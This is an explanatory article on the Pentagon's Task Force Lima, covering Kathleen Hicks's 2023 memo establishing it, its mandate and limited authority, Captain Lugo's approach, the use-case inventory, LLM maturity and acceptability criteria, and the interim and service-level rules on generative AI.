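# Task Force Lima: Kathleen Hicks's 2023 memo and the Pentagon's first mandate on generative AI

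## Why did the Pentagon create a generative AI task force in August 2023?

Task Force Lima was a temporary US Department of Defense group. From August 2023 to December 2024, it studied how the military should use generative AI, which is AI that produces content such as text, code or images on request. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced the group on 10 August 2023 and set out its mandate in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

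The deputy secretary is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian. In *Pentagon Priorities Amid Polycrises with Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks*, a conversation at the think tank CSIS, Hicks described the job as turning the president's and the secretary's strategic vision into budgets and capabilities. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*, from late 2023, the moderator recalled former defense secretary Robert Gates's remark that everybody in the department can say no, but only the secretary and the deputy can say yes. That power of approval helps explain why the order came from Hicks and not from the office that would do the work.

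That office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Hicks had created in February 2022. Its first permanent head, Craig Martell, described its origins to Congress on 9 March 2023, in a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024). The CDAO combined four organisations: the department's Chief Data Officer, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and Advana, an analytics office. According to OODA Loop's *DoD CDAO’s Task Force Lima to Explore Responsible Fielding of Generative AI*, it began operating in June 2022 to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. Martell arrived the same month. He had led machine learning at Lyft and Dropbox and AI teams at LinkedIn, and had been a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School for more than a decade.

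The Pentagon already had many AI projects by then. In August 2023, C4ISRNET reporter Colin Demarest wrote that the most recent public tally, from early 2021, counted at least 685, several of them tied to major weapons systems.

### How a language model produces text, and why some of it is false

A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model trained on very large amounts of text. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on one. Given some text, an LLM predicts the next word, as Stanford HAI's *LLMs Aren’t Ready for Prime Time. Fixing Them Will Be Hard* explains. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next in the training text. When a user asks a question, the model calculates probabilities for the possible next words. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete.

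Nothing in that loop checks a sentence against a record of facts. When the training text covers a subject well, the probable continuation is usually true. On an obscure subject, the model still produces text that looks right. A soldier who asks which paragraph of a regulation governs an unusual kind of leave may get a perfectly formatted paragraph number that does not exist. Engineers call a false statement that the model presents as fact a hallucination. Developers can make hallucinations rarer, for instance by connecting the model to trusted documents and having it cite them, but they have not eliminated them. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) still lists hallucination among the technical problems that limit where the military can use such systems, and according to a Joint Base San Antonio article for its personnel, the Pentagon's current generative AI portal reminds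 users to double-check everything it provides.

### From ChatGPT to the memo

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it had more than a million users within a week, according to Demarest. The CDAO's published plans did not change immediately. When Martell testified before the House Armed Services Committee the following March, he called data quality his number-one priority and listed four initiatives for 2023: a data layer to connect the military's command systems, shared services and infrastructure for building AI (which he called "scaffolding"), a trial corps of digital specialists, and better measures of business performance. None of the four was a generative AI project, though the office may well have had such work under way.

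In April, Maynard Holliday, the department's deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies, said that a planned Pentagon conference on trusted AI would discuss ways to reduce the "hallucinatory tendencies" of LLMs, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches ‘Task Force Lima’ to study generative AI for defense*. A Senate Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on military uses of AI the same month (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

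In May, someone at TechNet Cyber, an industry conference in Baltimore, asked Martell what he thought of generative AI. "Yeah, I'm scared to death," he replied, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023).

Martell said that ChatGPT's developers had trained it to write fluently, and that people believe fluent, authoritative prose even when it is wrong. He worried that Pentagon staff might trust its answers too much if vendors had not built in safeguards or given users a way to validate the output. He also worried about adversaries using a machine that writes persuasive falsehoods, which he called a "perfect tool for disinformation". He believed that no software yet existed to detect such text and warn readers, and he asked the vendors in the room to work on detection as well as generation.

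Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* reports that Martell was not necessarily against using military AI, even where the stakes are very high. He was bothered that tools this easy to use give the impression that nobody has to do the hard work of training and monitoring them. He argued that every model is already out of date by the time it is delivered, because its developers could only train it on old data.

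Other officials at the conference were more enthusiastic. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner directed the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides the department's networks. He had opened his keynote the day before with remarks delivered by an AI clone of his voice. He told reporters that he was not scared of generative AI, and he predicted that whoever learned both to use it and to protect against it would hold the high ground. DISA's chief technology officer, Stephen Wallace, listed back-office work, drafting contracts and labelling data as possible uses. Wallace, whose agency was one of those that would be buying the technology, and Martell, whose office was responsible for AI policy, disagreed about labelling data. Martell said that AI tools for this "just don't work", and that the method that works is for human experts to tell the machine what each example is.

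In June, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall announced that he had asked his Scientific Advisory Board for a small team to quickly study "generative AI technologies like ChatGPT" and their military applications. He also wanted a more permanent group to help the service understand AI as a whole and adopt it as fast as possible. In July, an Air Force software office held a session on the subject, and the speakers included the chief technology officer of Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East (U.S. Air Force, *Large Language Models/ChatGPT*, 2023). DISA had also put generative AI on its technology watchlist during the same fiscal year. By midsummer, at least one service and one large agency were making separate plans.

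### The reasons officials gave

Hicks's memo said the department faced "an imperative to explore" generative AI because the models' scale, speed and interactive capabilities might make the department more effective. At the same time, it had to find protective measures and reduce "a variety of related risks". The memo was no more specific about the benefits or the risks. Hicks came closest to explaining the benefits on 2 November 2023, when she spoke about AI in general while presenting a new departmental strategy. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), she argued that AI can make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate, which can determine whether the United States deters or wins a fight.

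Martell was more specific about the risks, naming "poorly managed training data" as a possible source of danger to national security in the announcement that accompanied the memo. An LLM reproduces patterns from its training text, so it can confidently repeat errors in that text or falsehoods that someone has planted there. The task force's closing summary also warned of "inadvertent spills" when employees query commercial chatbots, because whatever they type leaves the department's control.

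In his statement, Martell also said that adversaries might use generative AI themselves and try to disrupt American systems that depend on AI, continuing his argument from May. But the memo's public text does not mention adversaries.

The Pentagon also wanted to coordinate scattered efforts. Hicks had ordered the group "to minimize risk and redundancy", the press secretary, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, told reporters on the day of the announcement (Department of Defense, *Pentagon Press Secretary Air Force Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder*). Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, the task force's commander, explained in the CDAO's announcement (2023) that the redundancy arose because the services and combatant commands were "actively seeking" to use LLMs in intelligence, operational planning and business processes. He said his group would set priorities, cut duplication and supply "AI scaffolding", a term Martell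 had also used before Congress. Hicks, too, wanted the group to join up "disparate" research and development efforts.

Of these reasons, duplication best explains why the Pentagon chose a task force. Hicks could have addressed the risks with a warning or a ban, and the services were already pursuing the benefits on their own. A joint body makes sense when many units are separately buying, testing and writing rules for the same thing. It also fitted Martell's view of his office. In March, he had told Congress that it was fine for each service to build command-and-control systems for its own needs, and that the CDAO's role was to connect them.

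### Hicks's account in November 2023

At the 2 November briefing, Hicks said the department had launched Task Force Lima because it was "mindful of the potential risks and benefits" of LLMs, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. She added that most commercially available systems built on LLMs were not yet "technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, and that compliance was required for operational use.

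The department adopted those principles in February 2020, and Hicks later reaffirmed them, according to Mobility Engineering's *DOD Plans for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The five principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate judgment and care and stay answerable for what the AI does. "Equitable" means that the department must take deliberate steps against unintended bias. The department's published definition of "traceable" requires relevant personnel to understand the technology and how its developers made it, with auditable methods.

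Hicks did not specify which principle the commercial products failed. Traceability is the most likely, since customers can audit little when a company keeps its training data secret. A model that hallucinates would also be hard to count as reliable. Her judgment applied to the products of 2023, and she did not extend it to everything the military was trying. She said some units had made their own models by further training existing ones on clean, secure defense data for specific tasks. She thought some of these might make fewer factual errors than public tools, partly because their builders could design them to cite sources. People already used a few in their regular work, under human supervision, but she considered it too early to call most of them operational.

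### Did ChatGPT cause the task force?

The memo came little more than eight months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the chatbot prompted the task force. Demarest placed the task force amid "an explosion of public interest" in the technology. Kendall had mentioned ChatGPT when he requested his study, as had Martell in his warning.

Yet the memo's public text doesn't mention ChatGPT. Hicks opened by observing that generative AI was "growing in popularity, capability, and impact around the globe". Readers in the summer of 2023 would naturally have associated "popularity" with ChatGPT, but capability and impact were separate reasons to act, and a department that buys much of its technology from industry would have had to respond to them eventually. None of the public explanations of the task force by Hicks, Martell, Lugo and Ryder cited ChatGPT as the cause.

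Hicks's November remarks complicate the story further because, by her account, the military's interest in generative AI began before the public's. She said some components had started looking at the technology before ChatGPT and similar products "captured the world's attention". ExecutiveGov (2023) made the stronger claim that the department had begun experimenting with generative AI before ChatGPT's release. DefenseScoop's fuller account does not support that claim, since looking at a technology is less than experimenting with it, and a product can be on the market for a while before it attracts wide attention. Hicks also did not name the components, give dates, or say that the home-made models were older than ChatGPT.

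ChatGPT most plausibly contributed to the task force's creation by raising demand for generative AI within the services. It made an LLM available to anyone with a web browser, including service members, and over the following months agencies and commands began to make plans for the technology. Lugo described the demand from the services and commands, and Ryder gave redundancy and risk as Hicks's reasons for acting. The claim that ChatGPT produced most of the demand is an inference from the dates, but a reasonable one, particularly because generative AI was missing from Martell's list of initiatives in March and had a department-wide task force by August. The dates don't show how much of the work would have gone ahead without ChatGPT in the components that Hicks said had started early.

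## What did Hicks's memo order, and what authority did it give?

Hicks addressed her memo to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber) and the directors of the defense agencies. In the two pages that the Department of Defense made public, she said that she had "chartered" the task force and why, described its mission and asked the recipients to cooperate. The two pages do not mention a budget, staff numbers, deadlines, an end date or Lugo's name.

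### Two versions of the mission

Hicks wrote that the task force would "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor the implementation of generative AI technologies" across the department. The aim was to help the department design, deploy and use the technology responsibly and securely.

The department's press release used different verbs. It said the group would "assess, synchronize, and employ" generative AI, according to the full text in Seapower's *DOD Announces Establishment of Generative AI Task Force* (2023). The CDAO's own announcement used both versions, a few lines apart.

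"Assess" in the press release means much the same as "evaluate" in the memo. "Synchronize" also has a basis in the memo, since Hicks wanted a department-wide council to coordinate and synchronize generative AI activities. "Employ" has no basis there, and it could mislead. Soldiers employ a weapon when they use it in an operation, so a reader could picture a unit that runs AI tools on missions. Under the memo, the department deploys and uses the tools, while the task force advises on how to do so and monitors the results.

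In the memo, "develop" more naturally refers to the *implementation*, meaning the way the department introduces the technology, than to building models. Lugo took it that way. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (2023), he repeated the memo's four verbs and then said of the CDAO, "We're not here to build models. We're here to operationalize them." That is closer to "employ" than anything Hicks wrote, and it suggests that Lugo saw himself as helping units get tools into use, though the memo gave him no power to put a tool into use himself.

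### The CDAO and the five partner offices

Hicks told the CDAO to lead the task force and to chair it through the office's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, where Lugo worked. In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks had already made the CDAO's head a Principal Staff Assistant, one of the senior officials who each oversee a field on the secretary's behalf. The head of the CDAO reported directly to her, led "policy formulation" for data, analytics and AI, had access to all of the department's data and inherited some authority to buy technology.

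Hicks wrote only that the task force's work would be "consistent with" the CDAO's mission and authorities, and did not give it those powers. Its work therefore had to fit within what its parent office could already do.

Hicks also required it to work in "close collaboration" with five other offices, whose responsibilities she listed. The list largely follows the division of labour she had set out 18 months earlier in the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

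| Partner office | Responsibility in the 2023 memo | Lead role under the 2022 division |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Defense strategy; relations with allies and other US agencies | Coordinating technology policy with allies and other agencies |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Technology strategy; research through prototyping | AI policy from basic research to early prototypes |
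| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Oversight of acquisition strategies; industry; major technology-sharing agreements | Liaison with industry; technology sharing with allies |
| Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security | Intelligence, counterintelligence, security | Not covered |
| Chief Information Officer (CIO) | Communications, information systems, cybersecurity, command and control | Cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks |

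Suppose Lugo wanted a chatbot on a classified network. The CIO would be responsible for the network, the intelligence and security office would handle the security rules, and the acquisition office would oversee the buying strategy. Lugo could try to persuade all three, but the memo did not let him overrule any.

Officials also disagreed about the limits of the CDAO's own powers. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s …* (2024) found that CDAO and CIO officials disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant and therefore which of them was responsible for it. More than 60 official documents still formally belonged to the four organisations that the CDAO had absorbed.

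A permanent directive was supposed to settle such matters by June 2022, but it did not take effect until 18 November 2024 (Department of Defense, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, 2024), weeks before the task force closed. The task force therefore relied for nearly all of its existence on the authority of an office that had no permanent charter.

### The five objectives

The task force would "provide the framework and initiative" for the department to do five things. Read strictly, this wording assigned the five things to the department rather than to the task force.

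Hicks gave no examples, but the task force later made up a useful one. CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), a slide deck for a procurement forum, features an imaginary plans officer at a combatant command, Lieutenant Colonel Bob Stackhouse. He leads a group that has to update an operation plan, a huge document with many annexes. A logistics officer in the group asks an LLM about fuel consumption, and the planners scrutinise the text and citations it returns. The following illustrations, which are not projects the task force ran, show how the objectives might apply to Stackhouse's group.

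1. **Accelerate promising initiatives and joint solutions.** "Joint" means that more than one military service takes part. If Stackhouse's tool worked in a trial, the task force could help his command find computing power and bring in other commands with the same problem.
2. **Federate separate research and development efforts into a "community of practice".** To federate projects is to connect them while leaving each under its own management. Planners in Europe and the Pacific who were building similar tools could compare test results without merging their projects.
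3. **Evaluate solutions across doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy.** The task force would ask what else had to change before Stackhouse's group could rely on the software.
4. **Drive education and build a culture of responsible use.** Planners might take a short course on why they must open a cited document and check that it supports the LLM's answer.
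5. **Coordinate the department's dealings with outsiders.** Hicks listed other government agencies, foreign partners, educational institutions, civil society and industry. An AI company could hear one account of what military planners need, where otherwise several commands might each send their own.

The third objective uses a standard military checklist, usually abbreviated DOTMLPF-P. Planners use it to avoid treating every problem as a shortage of equipment. For Stackhouse's tool, it might raise these questions:

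| Heading | Illustrative question |
|---|---|
| Doctrine | Do the official methods for writing plans allow for machine-drafted text? |
| Organization | Does the planning group run the tool, or does the command's data team? |
| Training | Can planners spot a wrong fuel figure? |
| Materiel | Are the software and computing power good enough? |
| Leadership | Do commanders know when to distrust a draft? |
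| Personnel | Does the command have people who can maintain the system? |
| Facilities | Is there a secure building with enough electricity for the servers? |
| Policy | Do the rules allow classified plans in the model? |

Only the materiel question is about the technology itself. An LLM could do well in every software test and still be dangerous in a headquarters where nobody has learned to check its figures. The CDAO's closing summary used nearly the same list, with "leadership and education" in place of "leadership".

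The checklist also covers fields that belonged to officials outside the task force. For instance, under the 2022 division of labour, the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness leads on training and education. Hicks did not name that office as a partner, although two of the five objectives depend on it. Her list of partners begins with "this includes", so she did not exclude the office, but the omission is odd because she told the group to "drive education".

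The memo sets no numerical target, deadline or test of success for any of its objectives. Readers could check whether a community of practice existed, but not whether it was as large or useful as Hicks had intended.

### How a recommendation could become policy

Hicks wrote that the task force would provide guidance and make recommendations "for the relevant policy-making bodies to address". Suppose the task force had studied tools like Stackhouse's and concluded that planners may draft with an LLM if the software links every figure to a source document. This recommendation is invented, but the steps below come from the memo and from documents about the bodies involved.

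The task force's lessons would go first to the Responsible AI Working Council. The Department of Defense had formed the council to gather views on its 2022 plan for responsible AI (RAI), and the plan made it permanent. Under the plan, the department also told member organisations to appoint "RAI Leads" to carry out the plan and report obstacles. Through the council, every part of the department could learn of the linking rule, and a service that liked it could adopt it straight away. Hicks asked components to "empower their RAI leads" to use the task force's lessons.

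**CDAO Council.** If the rule needed a department-wide decision, it would move up to this body, which ranks as a four-star general's forum. According to Breaking Defense's *CDAO governing council aims for transparency, voice for key stakeholders* (2022), the CDAO set up the council to simplify about 20 working groups and forums it had inherited. Margaret Palmieri, the deputy CDAO, called it "our place to duke it out" before officials took business to the deputy secretary. The CIO could object there if it thought the linking software was insecure, as could a service that thought the software cost too much.

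Hicks wrote that matters would go on to the **Deputy's Management Action Group** "as appropriate". Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Senior Governance Framework* (2021), the deputy secretary chairs the group and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs it. It deals with budgets, resources and policy guidance for the whole department, and lower bodies vet issues before they reach it. Officials who disagree can have their positions reconsidered after a meeting. Even this group is formally advisory, because the directive defines a governance forum as a body that supports its chairs. A recommendation that reached the group would therefore have come back to Hicks, as chair, who had ordered the work.

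Lugo described a shorter route in November 2023, when he told DefenseScoop that his team would compile its deliverables for the CDAO Council "so they can then make a determination into policy". The two accounts are compatible, since "as appropriate" allows a matter to go no further than the council.

It is less clear how much the council could decide alone. In 2022, Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst at CSIS, asked which issues the council would decide and which it would only advise on. According to DefenseScoop reporter Brandi Vincent, Palmieri did not settle the point, but replied that the CDAO was ready to make whatever decisions the deputy secretary wanted to delegate.

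DefenseScoop reported that the task force had no authority to publish official guidance on generative AI. It needed approval from the CDAO's leaders for the interim rules it drafted. Lugo added that any service could issue stricter rules than those from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

Hicks also asked the components to cooperate rather than ordering them to, writing "I ask all Components to partner with the Task Force", though a request from the deputy secretary is hard to ignore. Under the public text, the group could collect information, bring people together, evaluate tools and advise. It could not issue policy, and Hicks gave it no stated power to fund or stop projects. The unpublished charter may have added some powers, though Lugo's account makes a power to issue policy very unlikely.

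### The withheld attachments and the reported deadlines

Hicks referred readers to two attachments for "specific roles and responsibilities": the task force's charter and a Generative Artificial Intelligence Coordination and Governance Plan. The public copy contains neither. Both of its pages carry the line "Unclassified When Separated from Attachments", which implies that the attachments needed more protection than the memo but does not specify how much more.

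On the day of the announcement, the trade news service Inside Defense noted that the department had publicly released the memo even though it was marked "CUI", for controlled unclassified information. That label covers material that is not secret but that the government still restricts.

Some of that week's press reports include details not in the two pages. Breaking Defense, citing the memorandum and linking to a copy, reported two deadlines. The task force was to assess generative AI use cases and make recommendations by the second quarter of fiscal 2024 (January to March 2024), and a plan for governance and oversight was due the following quarter.

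DefenseScoop's *Defense Department stands up generative AI task force* (2023) cited other items from Hicks's memo. These included interim guidance on risks and good practice, due within 45 days (by 24 September 2023), and a department-wide environment for rapid work with LLMs, scheduled for fiscal 2024. The article also listed goals that Hicks does not mention in the public text, such as identifying the generative AI projects already under way and recommending a long-term government plan.

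The reporters most likely saw a copy that included the charter, the governance plan or both. That would fit the CUI marking and the detail of the reports, since two outlets are unlikely to have each invented precise due dates and attributed them to the same memo. But this is an inference, so it is safer to describe these dates as reported deadlines than as terms of the public memo.

A later remark by Lugo also suggests that he was working from a longer list. In February 2024, in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), he called the guide "one of my deliverables" and said he could not claim "mission complete" without it. Hicks mentions no such guide in the public text. It was meant to address the risk that an LLM can combine harmless facts into a secret. Lugo gave the example of several scraps of information that together reveal where a unit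 will be, and when.

### How long the task force was meant to last

The 18-month figure comes from DefenseScoop's September 2023 interview with Lugo, who attributed the short timeline to "the immediate nature of the technology". The memo's public text does not describe the group as temporary. Lugo's team planned to write a transition strategy before disbanding that listed the people and assets needed to continue the work.

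A Pentagon spokesperson said in October 2024 that the department had anticipated "12 – 18 months" and had wanted to keep the timeline flexible, according to DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD’s plans for generative AI swirl* (2024). This agrees with Lugo's figure if 18 months was the upper limit, which would have fallen in February 2025. Lugo's figure is better evidence of the department's original intent because the spokesperson gave the range after the first 12 months had passed, when reporters were already asking about the group's future. The charter may have set the term, but neither Lugo nor the spokesperson cited it.

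### The name "Lima"

"Lima" is the NATO phonetic alphabet's code word for L, which stood for large language models. Lugo explained this in February 2024 to an audience that included Washington Post reporters. He said that the department had formed the group with LLMs in mind, and that it soon took on images and video as well, when the work moved from "phase zero" to "phase one" (Dou, Tiku and De Vynck, 2024, *Pentagon explores military uses of large language models*).

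The memo's subject line named a "Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Task Force". Hicks defined the group's field as generative AI "including LLMs", and her five objectives refer to generative AI without mentioning language models. The mandate therefore covered images and video from the day she signed it.

Lugo may have been describing the planning before the memo, when someone chose the name. His phrase "phase zero" would fit that, and so would Hicks's use of the past tense in writing that she had chartered the group. Or he may have meant that his team worked on text first and turned to images and video later. Either way, the group did not need a new order from Hicks to widen its work.

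## How did Captain Lugo turn the mandate into work?

Captain Lugo began work about two months before Hicks signed the memo. He had received a warning order, the military's term for advance notice to prepare, and used the time for planning that he called "phase zero". He explained this on a March 2024 panel, transcribed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). The group had already widened its scope beyond LLMs when it was formally created.

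Lugo, a Navy Supply Corps officer with nearly 30 years of service, had spent his career in logistics. He had a degree in mechanical engineering and had been writing code since high school, according to DefenseScoop. He had also studied operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions such as how much stock to hold. In his previous post, on the Navy's headquarters staff, he worked on replacing more than 200 old logistics systems with newer software. The task force was supposed to prevent that kind of duplication.

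Lugo thought the CDAO should use models and leave others to build them. In September 2023, he said the department had not yet decided whether to build its own. He was firmer at the March panel, where he said that a large general-purpose model cost about half a billion dollars to build and then needed constant refreshing, and that only a handful of companies made them. When the moderator, Gregory Allen, said that CDAO staff were not going to compete with OpenAI or Google, Lugo replied, "There is no point." He did not rule out adapting existing models for particular military jobs.

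Lugo wanted military officers involved because the use cases were military and the workflows came from operations. He told DefenseScoop that officers brought a "practical flavor" to the technical work. In the Stackhouse example, a logistics officer would know things that the engineer who set up the software might not, such as who relies on the fuel estimate next and how large an error the plan can tolerate.

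Lugo's core team had about 15 people in November 2023, DefenseScoop reported. He also had an "expanded team" of close to 500 contacts across the department, for whom the task force was a secondary duty. He said some were only "watching from the bleachers", while others were asking to take part. The core team was too small to survey the whole department alone, so it depended on these contacts to report what their units were doing.

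### Learn, accelerate and guide

Lugo divided the work into three phases. In the *learn* phase, the team asked the department which generative AI projects units were already running, which ones should go ahead and which they wanted to know more about. In the *accelerate* phase, it would help units with projects under way find tools, computing infrastructure, contracts and experts. In the *guide* phase, it would compile the results for the CDAO Council to consider as policy.

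One of Lugo's examples was a tool that answers questions from the military's many publications on personnel matters. In the learn phase, a unit with such a tool would describe it through the task force's online portal. The task force might then help the unit run a trial and record how often the tool misstated a rule and which safeguards reduced the errors. In the guide phase, the task force would use those records to develop test methods, risk assessments and department-wide rules. If it had written the rules first, it would have had to guess what units wanted and how the tools went wrong.

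The phases soon overlapped. In its slides of 30 November 2023, the CDAO called them "lines of effort" and added a fourth, for messaging. By March 2024, Lugo described the original three as ongoing. His team had also brought forward a set of interim rules from the guide phase because staff were already using the technology.

The clearest example of the accelerate phase came from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the CDAO ran every 90 days. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the series, described the ninth experiment at the March panel. Logistics staff from several combatant commands had a short time to recommend how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources, and the others worked without one.

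Allen asked how much the tool had helped. Strohmeyer said generative AI was proving valuable for finding information and writing first drafts, and that it was neither a panacea nor a "Pandora's box of evil". He gave no completion times, error rates or number of participants. His answer is reasonable evidence that the staff found such tools useful, but not that the tools led to better plans.

### Demand for the tools

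The task force had collected about 180 use cases by early November 2023 and close to 230 by late March 2024. They came from people as junior as E-3s, the third-lowest enlisted grade, and from organisations as senior as Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Lugo often mentioned the use case of sermon writing for chaplains, who he thought could safely use a public chatbot.

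In February 2024, Lugo said that in roughly 60% of the use cases, "all [DOD personnel] are asking for is a chatbot", according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'*. He cited about 180 use cases that month, so about 108 of them would have been requests for much the same thing. This repetition supported Hicks's case for joint solutions, since one well-run chatbot might have met many of the requests.

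Other projects were more specialised. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, Lugo said the Air Force had connected its aircraft data so that a maintainer could ask how a particular pump had performed the previous week and choose how to see the results graphed. He was most excited about code generation and people "conversing" with their machines, such as a fighter pilot telling a display what to show instead of working through menus.

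All of these totals measure demand. Lugo described the exercise as an inventory of the "demand signal", and a use case could be listed whether the unit had a working tool or only an idea. The totals do not show how many tools worked, saved time or made serious mistakes. The growth from 180 to 230 is also hard to interpret, because the portal stayed open and any new submissions would have lengthened the list. When the task force closed, the CDAO (2024) still said the opportunities "require experimentation and iteration to realize".

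### When is a tool good enough for a task?

Lugo gave email summaries, one of the proposed uses, as an example of a popular request that could still be risky. An officer could read a summary of the day's messages instead of reading them all. This "sounds great", he said, until the summary leaves out the one message telling the officer to be at a meeting with the boss.

Suppose a summary accurately covers 99 of an officer's 100 messages but omits the one about a meeting. The officer misses the meeting, even though the summary would get a perfect score on a test that looked only for hallucinations. Checking the summary's claims against their sources would not reveal the omission, because the missing message produced no claim to check. The officer could be sure of finding it only by reading all 100 messages, and then the summary would save no time.

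Yet the same software might be acceptable for summarising newsletters, where missing an item matters little. Whether a tool is good enough depends on the task as well as the model, so Lugo's team had to assess the two separately. **Acceptability criteria** set out what a task requires, such as a minimum level of completeness in a summary. A **maturity model** is a scale for rating how well an AI model performs each kind of work. Staff would then compare the rating with the requirement.

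Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, whose makers describe automation in levels. A car might drive itself safely on a dry motorway but need a human driver on an icy mountain road. In his analogy, the road conditions are the acceptability criteria, and the car's ability to handle them is its maturity. The officer's inbox has stricter criteria than the newsletters, just as the icy road is harder to drive than the dry one.

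In *Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (2024), William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, proposed making the comparison in three steps: listing the capabilities a use case needs, deciding how much its success depends on each, and assessing the LLM against those needs. For the email tool, the first step might produce "summarises accurately", "leaves out nothing urgent" and "writes clearly". In the second step, the officer would treat leaving out an urgent message as far more serious than clumsy prose. A model that wrote well but missed one urgent message in 50 could then fail the third step.

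The checking also has a cost, which Blair Johnson estimated in the same slides. He assumed that a person checks each answer and asks again until one is acceptable. If *H* is the time the person needs to do the task alone, *M* the time the model takes, *V* the time needed to check its answer and *p* the chance that the person accepts it, the gain in speed is:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{p \times H}{M + V}$$

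In Johnson's example, a person took 45 minutes to summarise ten pages and the model took 20 seconds, but checking the summary took 30 minutes. Even if the person accepted every answer, the work would go only about 1.5 times as fast, and if they accepted fewer than roughly two in three, the tool would waste time. The gain was much larger for a short computer script, which took five minutes to write by hand, three seconds by machine and 30 seconds to check, making the work up to nine times as fast. Johnson had little data, mostly from skilled people, and he warned that less skilled users might gain more. The formula also explains the trouble with the email tool. When checking means reading everything, *V* is about as large as *H*, and the gain disappears.

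Automated scoring would have made the maturity ratings easier to produce, but an early experiment reported in the slides was discouraging. The researchers tried SelfCheckGPT, a method that puts the same question to a model several times and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination. One version of the score had a minimal relationship with experts' ratings of accuracy, and another had none. The method would also be poorly suited to Lugo's problem, because a model that omits the same email every time gives consistent answers.

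Lugo's description makes the criteria sound like a threshold that a model has to reach. Streilein was more flexible, saying in GovCon Wire's *CDAO’s William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* that a low rating on the scale would not necessarily rule out a tool. The scale would show users what else their workflow needed, such as a person to verify the output. The two views are compatible if a unit can meet the criteria by combining a weaker model with a stronger human check. That check requires people who know the subject well enough to catch mistakes, and Lugo wondered whether the military would still have such experts in a generation or two if machines did the work through which people now become experts. Streilein planned to release a first version of the maturity model by the end of June 2024.

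### The interim guidance and the services' own rules

Staff needed some rules while this work went on. Lugo later said that his team took the interim guidance to the department within 30 days of the group's establishment, or by about 9 September 2023. But in an interview published on 27 September, after the group's kickoff meeting that month, he said the team would complete it "soon". He may have been counting an early draft. The guidance became public knowledge in November, when a CDAO spokesperson gave four of its points to DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*:

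1. Components should not impose outright bans. They should document the risks of each use, decide which are acceptable and justify that decision, and plan to reduce the rest.
2. Staff may enter only material approved for public release into publicly available tools. Classified and controlled unclassified information, including personal and health data, is off limits.
3. Staff remain accountable for decisions they make with the help of generative AI, and should check everything it produces.
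4. Staff should label documents that they created with its help, though the guidance only encourages this.

The department kept the text internal. Lugo told DefenseScoop that its classification level had prevented wide distribution, even though the document was meant to ensure, as he had said in September, that "everybody knows what their 'left and right limits' are".

Most of what the spokesperson described applied existing rules to a new tool. In March 2024, Lugo summarised it by saying that current policies still apply and a human is always accountable. A commander who acts on a chatbot's bad advice cannot blame Google or OpenAI. Lugo said this approach let people experiment while his team prepared more detailed guidance.

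The services could set stricter rules than the department, and two had acted before its guidance became public. In September 2023, the Navy's acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, wrote that commercial language models were "not recommended for operational use cases" until the Navy had investigated and approved security controls for them. She required human review of their output and testing of AI-written code away from live systems, according to Federal News Network. She also made leaders responsible for violations and unintended consequences in their organisations.

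The Space Force went further than the department. On 29 September, its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, temporarily barred its members from using government data in web-based generative AI tools without specific approval. She cited cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Federal News Network reported that the ban covered work publications even when the user entered only public information. Space Force members therefore could not use a public chatbot to shorten a press release without approval, although the department's guidance allowed this.

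The Space Force's pause affected at least 500 users of Ask Sage, a commercial platform that gives access to several companies' models, according to its founder, Nicolas Chaillan. He said about 6,500 people in the Air Force were still using it, even though the two services belong to the same military department. Chaillan had a commercial interest in the matter, but he also raised a practical objection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, he said that people who cannot use a tool at work may use it on their own devices, where the department has less control.

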